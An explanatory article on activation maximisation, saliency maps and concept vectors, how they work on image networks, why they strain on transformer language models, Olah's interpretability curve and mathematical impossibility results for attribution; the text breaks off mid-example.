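# Limits of activation maximisation, saliency maps and concept vectors as models grow

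## Three methods made for image networks, and how language models differ from those networks

Activation maximisation, saliency maps and concept vectors are methods for finding out what happens inside a neural network. Activation maximisation produces an input that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output. A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates examples of a concept a person has named, such as stripes, from other examples.

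Researchers developed activation maximisation, saliency maps and concept vectors between 2009 and 2018, mostly on networks that classify images. Those networks had from a few million to about a hundred million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest language models have many billions, and they take in and produce text. Many researchers think the three methods fail on such models. To judge whether they do, and whether the cause is the number of parameters or the kind of abstraction a large model learns, readers need some knowledge of how the methods and the networks work.

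### A convolutional network

Much of the early work used GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue (150,528 in all), and returns a probability for each category. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, put its size at 6.8 million parameters. That was small even for its time, as the winner two years earlier had twelve times as many.

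GoogLeNet has 22 layers between the picture and the probabilities. Each layer is a step of the computation that turns one block of numbers into another. A convolutional layer does this by sliding small filters across the picture. A filter is a grid of weights, and most of GoogLeNet's filters cover 1 by 1, 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. That last operation, max(0, z), is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Sliding one filter over the whole picture produces a map of where its pattern occurs. This map is called a channel, and researchers often treat a whole channel as a single neuron, or unit.

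Later layers apply their filters to the channels of earlier layers, so simple patterns can combine into complicated ones. The grid shrinks as the number of channels grows. The first layer produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions; layer 4a, in the middle, has 512 channels of 14 by 14; and the last module has 1,024 channels of 7 by 7. The network then averages each of these 1,024 channels over its 49 positions, and a final layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores, or logits. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

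Some of the neurons in between correspond to things people have words for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recounts that between 2014 and 2020 researchers found a neuron for cars whose activation depended on neurons for wheels responding below the body of the car.

All three methods use gradients. For any number the network computes, such as its score for "zebra", the gradient with respect to the picture is a list with one entry for each of the 150,528 input numbers. Each entry gives the rate at which the zebra score would change if that input number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the parameters. The interpretability methods leave the parameters unchanged and take gradients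 with respect to the input or the numbers in an inner layer.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed activation maximisation on the reasoning that the input to which a neuron responds most is a good first description of what the neuron does. Write a(x) for the neuron's activation on input x. They started from a picture of random pixels, computed the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, and moved every pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient:

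xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size. After each step they rescaled the picture to the average magnitude of the training pictures, since otherwise the activation could rise just because the pixel values grew. They repeated this until the activation stopped rising by much. Their networks were small, of types now rarely used, and trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. For each neuron they tried nine random starting pictures, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because there is no mathematical guarantee that the search can end in only one place.

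On networks that classify full photographs the bare procedure goes wrong. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show what happens when one maximises the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier of the AlexNet type. The network classifies the resulting picture as a bell pepper. A person sees only fine-grained noise. The remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x), the regulariser, which is large for pictures that look unnatural:

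x⋆ = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

"Argmax" is the x at which the expression in brackets is largest, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the sum of the squared pixel values as R(x) and a class score as a(x). It used the score before the softmax because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. Another common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Some regularisers are operations instead of penalties, such as a slight blur after every step.

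In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the best-known pictures, using GoogLeNet. They ran 2,560 steps per picture. Before each step they randomly shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. They also optimised the picture's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which slows the growth of fine speckle.

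A stronger regulariser is a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues describe searching over that generator's inputs, which limits the candidates to pictures it can produce. The results look far more natural, but Olah and colleagues point out that it becomes unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Other regularisers have the same problem to a lesser degree, because each one adds someone's assumptions about what pictures should look like. Without any regulariser, however, people cannot read the picture.

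Another approach is to collect the real photographs that activate a neuron most instead of synthesising a picture. Nguyen and colleagues object that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. A synthetic picture can separate the two, because the search adds only what raises the activation. However, it usually shows only one peak in the neuron's activation. For one GoogLeNet neuron, Olah and colleagues first obtained something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then optimised several pictures together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, and some of these had no eyes. Fur texture now seemed the better description, and the real photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

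For another neuron, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons. Olah and colleagues found such neurons in an image classifier with 6.8 million parameters and concluded from them that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

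### Saliency maps

Activation maximisation describes what a neuron responds to in general, whereas a saliency map concerns one input and one output, such as a photograph and its score for "zebra".

The simplest kind is the plain gradient, and Simonyan and colleagues justify it by way of a simpler model. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum over the whole range of possible pictures, but close to any one picture a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the entries of the gradient. So they run the picture through the network, choose a class score S, make one backward pass, and give the pixel in row i and column j the largest absolute gradient among its three colours c:

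M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on an inner layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, on the grounds that its channels respond to high-level things such as parts of objects while still keeping track of where in the picture these are. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j), and y the score for the class. Averaging the gradient of y over all Z positions of a channel gives that channel one weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero:

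αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the map's negative values because those positions probably belong to another class. The map has the same resolution as the layer, 14 by 14 for the VGG and AlexNet networks, so they enlarge it to lay it over the photograph. The score y need not be for an image class, and they also used the score for a word in a caption the network had produced, or for its answer to a question about the picture.

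Gradients have a defect that a function of one variable is enough to show. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a network that computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose an output y rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the output is 1, and it would have been 0 if x were 0, so x is responsible for all of it. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a plain-gradient saliency map gives x no importance. This is called saturation, and it happens whenever the input already contains enough evidence for the output that slightly more or less makes no difference.

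Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs they use an all-black picture. One moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient over the points on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For input number i:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

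In the example the baseline is 0, so the points on the path are x = 2α, with α running from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the path, and 0 for the rest. Its average is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the change in the output, y(2) − y(0), because the scores for all inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores add up to this difference.

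Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit x₁ with the whole change, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight path between them. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. So when inputs act jointly, a saliency map partly reflects a convention for dividing credit.

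### Concept vectors

Pixels are a poor vocabulary for explanation. Someone who wonders whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras would have to look through many saliency maps and guess. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaced the guess with a number. Their method is TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors, and it has six steps:

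1. Collect pictures that show the concept, here striped things, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations f(x) at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier on these activations, which means finding a flat boundary with the striped pictures on one side and the random ones on the other.
4. Take the vector v of length one that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept vector.
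5. For each picture x of the class in question, compute how fast the class score h would change if the activations moved a little way along v. This is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer, multiplied by the vector: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
6. Report the share of pictures for which S(x) is positive.

If the zebra score would rise for 70 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.7. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so 70 tiny increases and 30 large decreases would also give 0.7. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that also accounts for size.

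A few examples can be enough to define a concept vector. A test on the class "dumbbell", using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, found that the concept "arms" mattered more than the others tried. This agrees with an earlier observation that activation maximisation for dumbbells produces images of an arm holding the weight.

With small samples, though, the method can produce a vector even when the "concept" is a random set of photographs. Layer 4a of GoogLeNet has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations per picture, and in a space of that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 30 pictures from almost any 30 others. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept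 "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

### A transformer language model

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a type of network called a transformer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), transformers are now the main subject of research on the inner mechanisms of networks. A transformer's input is text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries. The transformer first replaces each token with a learned vector, called its embedding.

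From there on, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a head could carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model has to produce "are" or "is".

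The second part is the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. *Tracr* (2023) gives its formula as

MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂

The matrix W₁ turns the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, σ applies a simple function such as ReLU to each number in the list by itself, and W₂ turns the list back into a vector of the stream's length. Each number in the longer list is an MLP neuron, the nearest thing in a transformer to a channel of GoogLeNet. If r stands for the residual stream on entering a layer, the whole layer computes, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets it out,

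s = r + Attention(r)

r(next) = s + MLP(s)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, has 96 of these layers and 175 billion parameters, more than 25,000 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet.

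Besides size, two differences between image networks and language models directly affect the methods. In a convolutional network, position in a layer corresponds to position in the picture, so a channel's value at the top left depends mainly on the top left of the picture. In a transformer, attention can bring information from any earlier token to any later position. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream at one position is often reserved for information about other tokens. A strong activation at the word "cabinet" may therefore have little to do with cabinets.

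The other difference is in what can be inspected. Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate all its vectors, and rotate the matrices that act on them to match, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything. MLP neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful, because σ acts on each of them separately. But an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream holds the combined output of 100 times as many neurons as it has numbers. Elhage and colleagues expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret because it is so narrow, and they reported much less success with MLP layers than with attention heads.

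### What each method requires, and where text puts it under strain

Activation maximisation needs an input that can change by small amounts and that a person can look at. Erhan and colleagues assumed at the start that "the input patterns can be displayed and are meaningful for humans". A pixel can become 1% brighter, but no token lies partway between "cat" and "dog", so gradient ascent cannot change a token in small steps. A researcher can run gradient ascent on the embeddings instead, but the resulting vector will generally belong to no token, and replacing it with the nearest real token changes the activation. The alternative is to search strings of tokens directly, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and a neuron may respond only after several paragraphs of a certain kind.

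The regularisers are also hard to apply to text, because a sentence cannot be blurred or rotated by 5 degrees. The natural replacement is a penalty on text to which a language model assigns low probability. This is a learned regulariser, so it has the drawback that Olah and colleagues described for image generators.

Activation maximisation may do badly on language models partly for reasons unrelated to text. Zimmermann and colleagues note that researchers tuned the settings of feature visualisation (their name for activation maximisation) mostly for GoogLeNet. They also found no generally accepted way to apply it to vision transformers, even though these take ordinary pictures as input. When the method does badly on a language model, the discrete input, the architecture and the number of parameters are therefore all possible causes. A comparison with GoogLeNet can't separate them, because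 the two networks differ in all three.

Saliency maps work only if one number can express the output and one score can express how each part of the input matters. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to text, including a translation system that turned "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". They made a separate map for each output token, which is manageable for a phrase this short. The maps looked sensible, with "and" getting the highest score for "und", and "morning" the highest for "morgen".

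Suppose instead that a model answers a prompt of 2,000 tokens with 500 tokens of its own. There is now one map for each token of the answer, and because each of those tokens becomes part of the input for the next, the 500 maps contain about 1.1 million scores. At 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map (Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for the translation system), the total is 10,000 to 150,000 calculations. Adding up the log-probabilities of all 500 tokens would allow a single map for the total, but that map would concern the exact wording of the answer. The reader probably wants to know why the model took one side of a question, which it could have done in many other words.

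A separate score for each word cannot express how the words affect one another. In "not guilty", for example, the effect of "not" depends on the word after it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. Long documents contain many of these interactions, such as a definition on page 2 that changes the meaning of a clause on page 40. The method's baseline is also less natural for text than for pictures. A black image is a valid input to an image classifier, but the usual baseline for text, a vector of zeros in place of each embedding, does not correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues still found that it worked well, which they attributed to training leaving unimportant words with small embeddings. Grad-CAM needs a late layer whose positions still match positions in the input, and attention weakens that match.

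To use concept vectors, a person must be able to name the concept and supply examples of it, and the network must have a layer in which a flat boundary separates those examples from others. The input does not have to be continuous, because the method makes small changes only to the network's activations, so in this respect it suits language models better than activation maximisation does. Thirty sentences are also as easy to collect as thirty photographs. Kim and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left audio, video and sequences to future work.

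Good example sets for concept vectors are harder to build from text than from images. Pictures of striped objects can vary in nearly everything except the stripes, but sarcastic or false sentences tend to differ from sincere or true ones in topic, length and word choice too, and the classifier may learn any of these differences instead. The researcher also has to decide where to measure. GoogLeNet has one block of activations per layer for each picture, while a transformer has a separate vector at every token, and in a long conversation the concept may apply to only a few tokens. TCAV's final score also requires a class of inputs and a score for that class. Open-ended answers have neither, so the researcher has to choose a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins with a refusal.

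Building a concept vector requires examples of the concept, so researchers can only look for concepts they have already thought of. Kim and colleagues raised the possibility of finding concepts automatically, and sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to do so. These are networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

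## Olah's curve: is it size or the kind of abstraction that makes a model hard to read?

Chris Olah believed that neural networks become easier to read as they get better, at least up to a point. He helped make the best-known pictures of GoogLeNet's neurons, and in 2019 he led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of image networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) presented his belief as a curve, and the argument over whether growth makes models harder to read starts from that curve. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah and stressed that it was an interpretation. Olah commented under the post that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

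Hubinger used the curve to answer the safety worry that people might lose the ability to inspect AI systems just as those systems become powerful. Olah thought people could in principle translate an entire network into code they understand, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. Whether anyone could do this for an advanced system depends on how fast the difficulty grows.

### The shape of the curve

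The horizontal axis is the strength of the model and the vertical axis is how interpretable it is, though neither has units. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are at the left end. A linear regression might predict a house's price as a weighted sum of its floor area and its age. Such a model is easy to read because each weight gives the effect of one input.

Somewhat stronger models lie in a dip, the "valley of confused abstractions". Olah theorises that they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use concepts that only roughly match. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example from language. A model like GPT-2 may be too small to represent "cheese" and "fromage" as essentially the same thing, while a bigger model may be able to. Someone looking for the small model's concept of cheese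 would then find only fragments of one.

As models get stronger still, the curve rises. A model with enough capacity can form the right concept, and people recognise it if they use it themselves. Hubinger's example is that InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) is more interpretable than AlexNet, the much larger network that won the ImageNet competition two years earlier. InceptionV1 is both stronger and smaller, so the example supports a claim about strength, not size. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that features often become crisper as networks become larger, and also as they become stronger.

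Olah expected interpretability to stop rising at around human-level performance. Beyond that, concepts would stay crisp but become alien. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any person, would sit on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could still learn them, though with increasing effort as models move down the slope. He had already seen a mild version of this when he learned from image classifiers ways to tell dog breeds apart. Researchers have since looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess. Hubinger thought the final fall occurs only because the reader is an unaided human. With a suitably assisted overseer, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

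Models in the valley and models past human level are both hard to read, but the methods should fail on them in different ways. In the valley, there may be no clean direction that a concept vector could represent. Past human level the direction may exist, but nobody has a name for the concept or a set of examples to train on. Activation maximisation would produce a muddled pattern in the valley and perhaps a consistent one that nobody recognises past human level.

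### The observations behind the curve

Olah later played the curve down. Replying to the LessWrong post, he wrote that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, which might or might not be true. He did think there was some trend of models becoming harder to understand and then easier, and he listed the cases he had in mind:

- A network without a hidden layer, trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), is easy to understand. Each digit's score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, and one can display the weights as a picture.
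- An MNIST network with one hidden layer is very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional networks for MNIST or CIFAR, a set of tiny colour photographs, are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few neurons that people can interpret.
- InceptionV1 is noticeably easier again.

Olah described these observations as qualitative, and neither rigorous nor systematic. They are also badly suited to separating causes, because the number of parameters never changes alone from one model to the next. The step from no hidden layer to one also changes the architecture. The step to AlexNet changes the architecture, the size and the data. InceptionV1 learned from the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet, but it has a different architecture and fewer parameters.

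### Olah's list of explanations

Olah offered several explanations for the trend and suspected that quite a few of them contribute. One is the original idea of limited capacity. He added that the bad heuristics a weak model falls back on can be much more complicated than the right concept.

Another explanation is overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training examples instead of learning what carries over to new ones. ImageNet is harder than MNIST, so networks trained on it may overfit less severely, which would make AlexNet clearer than the digit networks. Overfitting accounts less well for the difference in clarity between AlexNet and InceptionV1, which were trained on the same data, although InceptionV1 is smaller and may have less room to memorise.

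*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) reports an experiment on this point. In 2021, Olah called its result perhaps the most rigorous one suggesting that better models are more interpretable. Hilton and colleagues trained convolutional networks to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. They varied only the number of training levels, from 100 to 100,000, and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features of each network by whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its influence on the network's output made sense.

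The share of features rated interpretable, averaged over the four ratings, was 20% with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. The share of new levels that the networks completed rose from about 63% to 99%. So in this case more varied data made a network of fixed size both more capable and easier to read. But the ratings were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and their hypothesis "highly unproven".

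Activation maximisation failed on the same game, even for the network trained on many levels. It produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer but the first, although many channels responded to coins, enemies or obstacles in real game frames. Hilton and colleagues tried stronger regularisers, other objectives and more varied graphics, but none of these helped. They think the game requires so little vision that the network relies on shortcuts, such as small configurations of pixels, which behave unpredictably on images unlike the game. This was a small image network with continuous input, so neither model size nor text input can explain the failure.

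Olah's list also includes superposition, which the stronger networks may have less of. He noted that in some cases a model with more neurons stores fewer features in superposition. But in the 80,000 Hours interview he had also said that a larger model can represent more useful things, so it needs more neurons as well as having more. He did not know whether polysemantic neurons disappear in very large models. Superposition alone therefore doesn't settle whether a model becomes clearer as it grows.

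These causes may also work together. A feature that comes from overfitting responds to very specific cases, so it is rarely active, and rare features can share neurons with little interference. If two unrelated features each occur in one in 1,000 inputs, they occur together in only one in a million. An overfitted network might be hard to read because its features overlap, even if each would make sense on its own. The heuristics of a weak model might lead to superposition in a similar way.

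Olah also acknowledged that the trend might be specific to vision models, or even to the ones he had studied. Nick Cammarata continued the dispute in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's unreadable neurons and that the cause was the model's architecture.

### Nanda's objection from language models

Neel Nanda, who had worked with Elhage on transformer circuits, doubted that the valley exists for language. He argued that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". Olah had found tiny image models very hard to read, but tiny transformers were fairly easy.

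The LessWrong post tries to defend the curve by suggesting that one-layer transformers could belong with linear regression at the simple end, while current language models are still in the valley. This fits what Nanda described, but so does a curve that only falls, and one commenter suspected that every model so far goes deeper into the valley. Telling the two apart would require language models strong enough to come out of the valley. The post also notes that GPT-3 is hard to place because it was already better than people in some respects.

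Another commenter guessed that how readable a model is depends on the kind of input it takes. Discrete data such as tokens may suit clean, logical algorithms, while an image network needs many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. They had found a tiny network for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) very clean. Someone else proposed changing the curve's vertical axis to the total amount of ability that people can explain. A one-layer transformer might then score low even if it were almost fully understood, because it can do so little.

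Olah answered that superposition is probably "really the driving force" in language models, because their features are typically much sparser than those of vision models. A feature for one chemical compound or one novelist, for example, is inactive on nearly all text. Language models would then be hard to read for a reason that has little to do with confused concepts. Superposition alone does not explain why a one-layer transformer should be easier to read than a large one, since the smaller model also learns from text full of rare features and has fewer neurons to represent them.

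Part of the disagreement may come from studying different components, since Elhage and colleagues had succeeded mainly with attention heads. Cammarata recounts that when Anthropic researchers examined the MLP neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. So "easy to read" seems to fit the attention heads of tiny transformers but not their individual neurons.

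The choice of measure can reverse the answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them.

### Understandable concepts that nobody can recover

About a year after Hubinger's post appeared, Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a review of it. Even if advanced models use concepts that people could easily understand, people may not be able to find those concepts in the weights. Human brains contain concepts that humans understand, yet neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering them from neural wiring and chemical levels.

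Filan also thought the evidence from image classifiers was weak. The classifiers' concepts appear close to human ones, but it is hard to reason confidently about a concept without knowing how the network constructs it. Activation maximisation gives bizarre pictures when the search is wide enough, which suggested to Filan that people don't know what the neurons represent. Filan's other example was Go, where players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game from the programs' internals.

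Olah's team had by then published work on what goes on inside networks, but Filan did not expect their method of inspecting weights and neurons by hand to scale. Olah told 80,000 Hours that scaling was probably what scared him most, and that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 has 3.5 million times as many. He hoped that recurring patterns would shorten the work. In one group of neurons that detect curves at different angles, noticing the symmetry had simplified the circuit by a factor of 50. Even several savings of that size would leave a great deal to read, so a large model could still be hard to understand as a whole even if each of its concepts is crisp.

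### What each explanation predicts

The table below lists predictions that follow from the mechanisms in Olah's explanations, though he did not make them himself. "Clearer" means that people can correctly describe a larger share of a network's neurons, and the predictions apply to models below human level. The last row covers the possibility that large models are hard to read only because they contain more.

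| Explanation | More parameters, same architecture and data | New architecture, same size and data | More varied data, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Clearer | Clearer if it can express better concepts | No clearer, and perhaps less clear, because the same capacity must cover more |
| Overfitting | No clearer, and less clear if the network memorises more | Clearer only if the network memorises less | Clearer |
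| Superposition | Clearer only if neurons increase faster than features worth storing | Clearer if it provides more neurons or reduces their sharing | Less clear if there are more features to store |
| Overfitting that causes superposition | Depends on whether extra neurons outweigh extra memorising | Clearer if it reduces memorising or sharing | Clearer, with less sharing of neurons |
| Quirks of vision | Results for images need not hold for text | Results for images need not hold for text | Results for images need not hold for text |
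| More parts to read | Same share describable, but more work in total | No change | No change |

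## Mathematical limits on what the methods can show

The methods have limits that follow from mathematics alone, regardless of what makes networks easier or harder to interpret as they change. Some of these limits apply equally to a network with two inputs and to a language model. Others depend on how many features a network stores and how many neurons it stores them in.

### Saliency maps and the effect of changing an input

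*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any saliency method that is both complete and linear, a feature's score does not establish how the model would respond if that feature changed, though people tend to read it that way. A large positive score for an applicant's income does not imply that a higher income would help them get a loan, and a score of zero for the watermark on an X-ray does not imply that the model ignores it.

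Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Here the baseline can also be a set of inputs, in which case the change is measured from their average output. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input number, each number gets the score that its own function would give it alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular version of the Shapley–Shubik method that fills in the switched-off inputs from other examples.

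The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of two straight pieces further away. ReLU networks of modest size meet this condition.

One input number is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Consider three models whose outputs run in straight lines between the values below and continue in the same direction beyond 1:

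| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the input above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

A and B have the same score but respond to the change in opposite ways. A and C are identical near 1 but have different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct a model with any combination of score and local behaviour by bending the function between the input and the baseline. The argument also applies to models with many inputs, because one can choose models that use only the input in question, and linearity then reduces the problem to one dimension.

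Suppose someone sees only the score and has to say whether the output would rise or fall. If their rule is guaranteed to recognise at least 80% of falls, it can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 20% of rises. They could get the same guarantees by ignoring the score and randomly answering "fall" 80% of the time.

This is a worst-case guarantee over all models in the class, and the networks people actually train might behave better than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the score was wrong for at least a quarter of the curves. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and compared the scores with the effect of changing an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient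 and similar local methods did better on some of the tables, but not on the images.

The theorem does not apply to some tasks. If the model is linear, the scores are reliable. For a sufficiently small change to the inputs, the plain gradient is enough because it measures the effect of such changes. For larger changes, one can run the model on the changed inputs. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by more than 1% when the inputs change by 5%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the input. By the paper's formula, five evaluations of the model catch over 90% of real effects for one input. For ten inputs together, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so testing all combinations of words in a long prompt this way is infeasible.

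The gradient's exemption is also narrow. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user can learn about a model's other predictions from an explanation of one. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation rules out some pattern of other predictions that was possible before. If the user knows only that the model computes a differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because the function may bend just beyond the point where the user measured the gradient. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the gradients and curvatures are small. SHAP is similarly uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. The proofs concern tabular data.

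The limits in both papers depend on how complicated the function could be. The number of parameters matters only because a very small network cannot compute complicated functions, and networks much smaller than GoogLeNet can already compute them. A large network that has learned a smooth function could even be easier to explain than a small one that has learned a jagged function. This is compatible with Olah's curve, but the user would have to know in advance that the function is smooth.

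### Activation maximisation and a neuron's response to everything else

Activation maximisation has a similar problem, because knowing where a function is highest is little help in predicting its value elsewhere. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) formalises this as a theorem. The theorem assumes a better version of the method than anyone has, in which the user gets the exact inputs that activate the neuron most and least, along with both activations. The user may then apply any rule to predict the neuron's activation on a new input.

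Suppose a user has the two pictures that maximise and minimise a neuron's activation, knows both activations, and wants to predict the activation on a new input. Ignoring the pictures and always guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the neuron's range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the neuron belongs to a neural network trained to minimise its errors on a dataset. For every such neuron, another has the same two pictures and activations but responds very differently to some other input. The user can't even be sure whether the activation on a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

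A neuron with two inputs already shows the difficulty. Let both inputs be pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, and compare

a = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

b = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

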